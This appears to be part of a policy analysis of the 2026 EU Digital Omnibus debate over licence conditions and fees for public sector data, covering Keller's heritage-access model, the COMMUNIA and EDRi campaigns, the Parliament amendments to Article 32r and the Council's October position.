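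Keller replied to Hansen and Badii in Open Future's *Beyond Control and Compensation* (2026). He agreed with Hansen about the Virginia protocol but said his own proposal would leave existing access open. Conditions would apply only to a new service, which institutions would build at considerable cost because AI companies want it. He pointed out that both critics had praised Wikimedia Enterprise, which also charges large companies and gives public-interest users better terms. Badii accepted Wikimedia Enterprise because it adds a new service without closing the old one, and Keller adopted that as a test for his own model.

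Keller also changed the model after Hansen's criticism. The December paper had separated commercial from non-commercial uses and let institutions decide some requests case by case. Keller now proposed to sort users by size and resources and publish standard terms for each group. Research institutions, civil society organisations and open source projects would qualify automatically for free bulk access, without needing a lawyer. Large companies would help pay for the service and for digitisation, which Keller called reciprocity. This brought the heritage model closer to the Omnibus, where the fee also depends on who the user is.

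Keller's answer about Marwa is weaker. He argued that someone with few resources would need only the free API, and that anyone able to use a whole collection must have engineers, computing power and the backing of an institution. But the text of thousands of books fits on a laptop, and a developer can rent computing power by the hour. The free tier would help Marwa if she worked at a university or on an open source project, but it might not cover her as an independent developer with a small commercial product. A free tier for small firms would be a simple way to include her.

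The financial case is also uncertain. Wikipedia changes every minute, so companies have reason to keep paying for fast access. Most heritage collections change slowly, and the December paper noted that an AI developer usually collects training data once and can reuse it for many models. AI systems that look up items while answering questions need repeated access, but the paper proposes providing this through the API on the same terms for everyone. Keller said it was an open question whether the Wikimedia approach could raise meaningful sums for European heritage data, and thought institutions would have to act together to find out.

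## Open Future's allies and the response of Parliament and Council

In 2026 Open Future's objection to special licence terms became part of a wider campaign led by COMMUNIA and supported mostly by Wikimedia chapters, libraries and other open-knowledge groups. The better-known campaign against the Digital Omnibus, run by digital rights groups, is about the GDPR. A few organisations support both, but the campaigns ask lawmakers for different things.

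### COMMUNIA's campaign for open licences

Early in 2026 COMMUNIA answered the Commission's consultation on the draft. It saw clear benefits in replacing the Open Data Directive with a regulation, but complained that the Commission should have consulted more widely before publishing the proposal. In February it set out its demands in the one-page *What the Digital Omnibus means for Open Data* (2026). It asked lawmakers to delete Article 32r(4), which allows special licence conditions for very large enterprises, and to rely on the higher fees in Article 32q(6) instead. It also asked them to strengthen Article 32r(3), on standard licences.

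COMMUNIA repeated the demands on Articles 32r(3) and 32r(4) in an open letter to Members of the European Parliament on 6 July 2026, which Open Future signed. The published list has 39 signatories, three of them added after the deadline. Seven are from the Wikimedia family of organisations, five from Open Knowledge and three from Creative Commons. Libraries and archives form another large group, which includes EIFL (Electronic Information for Libraries), Knowledge Rights 21, and the Spanish and Portuguese professional associations.

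The letter exaggerates when it says that special licence terms would prevent Wikipedia, Wikidata and OpenStreetMap from re-using public sector information "altogether". The Commission's draft protects high-value datasets, and files that public bodies have already released under CC BY keep that licence. The danger is to other data that public bodies release in future.

The signatories endorsed fees more cautiously than Open Future did. They called differentiated charging feasible where a public body controls access by technical means, such as an API. In its notice about the letter, Open Future called the Commission's fees "a welcome and proportionate way to address power asymmetries" and a basis for conditional access to heritage collections. The letter doesn't discuss whether a public body should be able to charge for re-use itself, or for the cost of producing the data, as Article 32q(6)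 would allow. Wikimedia or EIFL may therefore disagree with Open Future about how far fees should go, and signing the letter does not commit them to Open Future's Paradox of Open.

COMMUNIA also drafted amendments for lawmakers. EIFL hosts the document, and EIFL's *Protect access to Europe's public sector data* urged Parliament to reject actor-specific licences. For Article 32r(3), COMMUNIA proposed that member states "shall encourage the use of standard licenses". This would restore a weak duty from the existing Open Data Directive. No public body would have to use a standard licence, and a standard licence need not be open, since a ministry can write its own standard terms.

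### The campaign against the GDPR changes

Neither EDRi nor noyb, an Austrian organisation that brings privacy complaints against companies and authorities, signed the July letter. Their campaign focuses on personal data. For its *Ranking* (2026), noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules and ranked members of Parliament by whether their amendments would strengthen or weaken privacy.

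EDRi's *A step back from the brink, but the risks remain* welcomed a first Council compromise that dropped the new definition of personal data and the wider definition of scientific research. The compromise also left out a proposal to weaken Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects people against harmful automated decisions. EDRi still considered it safest to reject the Digital Omnibus entirely.

Rejecting the data omnibus would give COMMUNIA and Open Future part of what they want. It would eliminate Article 32r(4) and keep in force the Open Data Directive, which encourages standard licences. But it would also eliminate the higher fees for very large enterprises and the single regulation that COMMUNIA welcomed. For the signatories of the July letter, a better result would be a data omnibus with one paragraph removed and another improved.

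Both campaigns distrust changes that could help the largest technology companies. Three digital rights groups, epicenter.works, D3 and Digitale Gesellschaft, signed the July letter, and Open Future had joined EDRi in 2025 in opposing delays to the AI Act. This cooperation on particular texts doesn't show that Open Future shares the rights groups' detailed positions on the GDPR.

The two causes can also conflict. For example, an open-knowledge group would want a public register of companies and their directors released under CC BY so that anyone could combine it with other data. A privacy group might first ask whether the register should include the directors' home addresses.

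### Article 32r in Parliament

Almost all of Parliament's political groups criticised the Omnibus when the Commission defended it there in early 2026, as Monika Ermert reported for the German news site heise. The data omnibus then went to two lead committees, industry and research (ITRE) and civil liberties (LIBE). Other committees can send them non-binding opinions.

Brando Benifei, who is responsible for the opinion of the legal affairs committee (JURI), was the first of the drafters to address the licence clause. In the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), dated 5 June, he accepted that lawmakers may address the economic power of very large companies, but wrote that this should not fragment licensing. His amendment 59 would make open licences the default, which goes further than the wording COMMUNIA later proposed. But he kept the special conditions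 for very large enterprises. Amendment 60 would forbid only conditions that limit or "negatively affect" what researchers, non-commercial users and open knowledge projects can do with the data.

COMMUNIA called this a contradiction in *JURI rapporteur tries to save open government data* (2026). For example, Amendment 60 would exempt the volunteer with the relief map from the special terms, but Wikimedia Commons would still refuse the map.

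A court might read the amendment more strictly. A condition that keeps a map out of Wikimedia Commons does "negatively affect" an open knowledge project, and on that reading almost every special condition would be unlawful. But someone would have to bring the case, and the start-up with the flood-warning app would have less protection because Benifei's list does not include small commercial firms.

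Benifei also departed from the Commission's proposal on two points that Open Future had been fairly content with. His draft would let public bodies keep some access to company data outside emergencies and would strengthen the registration and supervision of data intermediation services. Both changes are closer to EDRi's position than to Open Future's December 2025 assessment, although the first would also preserve more of what Open Future had sought during the Data Act negotiations.

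The lead committees' draft report followed on 25 June. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, the draft included new rules on data intermediation and largely preserved the GDPR safeguards from an earlier civil liberties draft. The Austrian Economic Chamber's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (WKO, 2026) describes tighter limits on the use of data for advertising, profiling and AI training.

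The two rapporteurs, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, left the Commission's licence clause unchanged but took up another of COMMUNIA's concerns, the exclusive deals that libraries and museums make with companies that digitise their collections. The company pays for the scanning and in return controls the commercial use of the scans for a time. Under the current directive, such exclusivity should "in general" not exceed ten years. COMMUNIA estimated in its *Draft Digital Omnibus report* (2026) that two million public-domain books are still under exclusive arrangements.

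Salla and Kaljurand proposed limiting exclusive deals to ten years, or five for gatekeepers, with renewal only if a public body shows that it is strictly necessary and in the public interest. COMMUNIA welcomed the limit but wanted no renewals. It did not object to the stricter rule for gatekeepers, which is consistent with its view on licences. A shorter exclusive deal takes a privilege away from one company and gives everyone else more freedom to use the books, whereas a special licence adds a restriction that other users have to work around.

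The July letter reached Parliament nine days before the lead committees' 15 July deadline for amendments. Members tabled more than 1,800 amendments, according to *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026) by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ (GFOSS), the Greek open technologies alliance, which signed the letter. Amendments 831 to 834, from the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew group, the Greens and The Left, would delete Article 32r(4). Amendment 835, from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), would keep the paragraph but limit it to allowing higher charges for very large enterprises.

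| Text | Standard licences, Article 32r(3) | Special conditions, Article 32r(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | Public bodies must make them available | Allowed for very large enterprises |
| JURI draft opinion | Open licences by default | Kept, with protection for research, non-commercial use and open knowledge projects |
| Lead committees' draft report | As in the Commission's draft | As in the Commission's draft |
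| COMMUNIA's proposal | Member states must encourage them | Deleted |
| Amendments 831–834 | Not covered | Deleted |
| Amendment 835 (EPP) | Not covered | Reduced to higher fees |

Members of all five groups also tabled amendments (826 to 830) to defend open data principles in Articles 32r(2) and 32r(3). ΕΕΛΛΑΚ concluded that the lead committees were now well placed to agree on a text that would address the campaign's concerns.

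That optimism is reasonable. The four groups that want to delete the paragraph hold fewer than half of Parliament's seats, but with the EPP they have a comfortable majority. All five groups would end special licence terms in some form. Still, an amendment in committee doesn't bind the rest of a member's group, and negotiators working through 1,800 amendments may trade a minor clause for something they care about more.

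The EPP's version also leaves it unclear whether the power to charge in the article on licences adds anything to Article 32q(6), which already allows higher fees. Deletion avoids the risk that a public body reads this second power as permission to write a payment clause into the licence itself. Such a clause would bring back the restriction on free copying that Felix Reda thought necessary to collect higher fees.

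It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. It arrived after the legal affairs committee's deadline for amendments. Only two members of that committee, one Green and one from the EPP, tabled amendments on open data principles, and they kept the special conditions. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ suggested that the missed deadline was a likely explanation. But COMMUNIA had been making the same demands since February, and the committee's members may have seen less need to act because Benifei had already covered the subject.

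### The Council's position

National governments took longer than planned on the data omnibus. Their officials discussed it at seven meetings between January and June and worked through five compromise texts, according to a Council report from June 2026. On 8 June the ambassadors gave guidance on the main disputes, which included trade secrets, a central signal for cookie choices and the lack of an impact assessment, but not the re-use of public data.

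The Council was due to agree on its position at the end of June. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to the Czech industry association AAVIT, and the item came off the agenda. The Irish presidency announced an agreement on 21 October, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Tomas Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany objected partly because there was no impact assessment.

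The Council rejected the Commission's most far-reaching privacy proposal and kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. That definition and the rulings of the Court of Justice would still determine whether the GDPR applies to the software company that receives a hospital's coded patient records. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities had also opposed the proposal.

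The Council added new rules on pseudonymisation, with guidance from the European Data Protection Board so that national authorities apply them consistently. Rudl wrote that the definition stays the same only on the surface, because the new rules are meant to make AI training easier. Companies with a legitimate interest could also train AI on personal data they have not pseudonymised, and people would keep a right to object. The Council rejected the browser settings for privacy choices and preferred a longer list of cookies that need no consent.

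The position is document ST 14756/26. White's account of it covers the GDPR, cookies and cybersecurity incident reporting, but does not mention fees or licences for public sector information. Earlier drafts show where the talks on Articles 32q and 32r had been heading, but not what the October text contains.

In the spring, the Council presidency's draft still included special licence conditions. The presidency added that member states could further specify which companies count as very large enterprises under these conditions, according to *Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The Commission's draft had left the definition open, and this addition would have formally allowed it to differ between countries. In its comments on a later draft, the Czech government asked the Council to avoid separate national definitions so that the rules would work the same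 way everywhere.

That dispute was about who should face special conditions. The July letter and amendments 831 to 834 reject the conditions altogether, so a Council text like the spring draft would leave Parliament and the Council far apart.

Parliament and the Council may also disagree about when public bodies can demand data from companies. The presidency's draft of 29 May kept the Commission's restriction to public emergencies and tightened it. A public body could demand data to respond to an emergency only after the authorities had formally determined or declared one. Benifei's draft would still allow some access for other public-interest tasks. If the Council kept its May wording in October, an environmental agency that wants a delivery company's data for its work on air quality would have to rely on Parliament to preserve that access.

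As of early December 2026, Parliament had not voted on its position. Rudl reported that Parliament expects to have one in February 2027. Parliament and Council can begin negotiations, with the Commission taking part, only after Parliament has its position. The Open Data Directive continues to apply until the two agree on a law.
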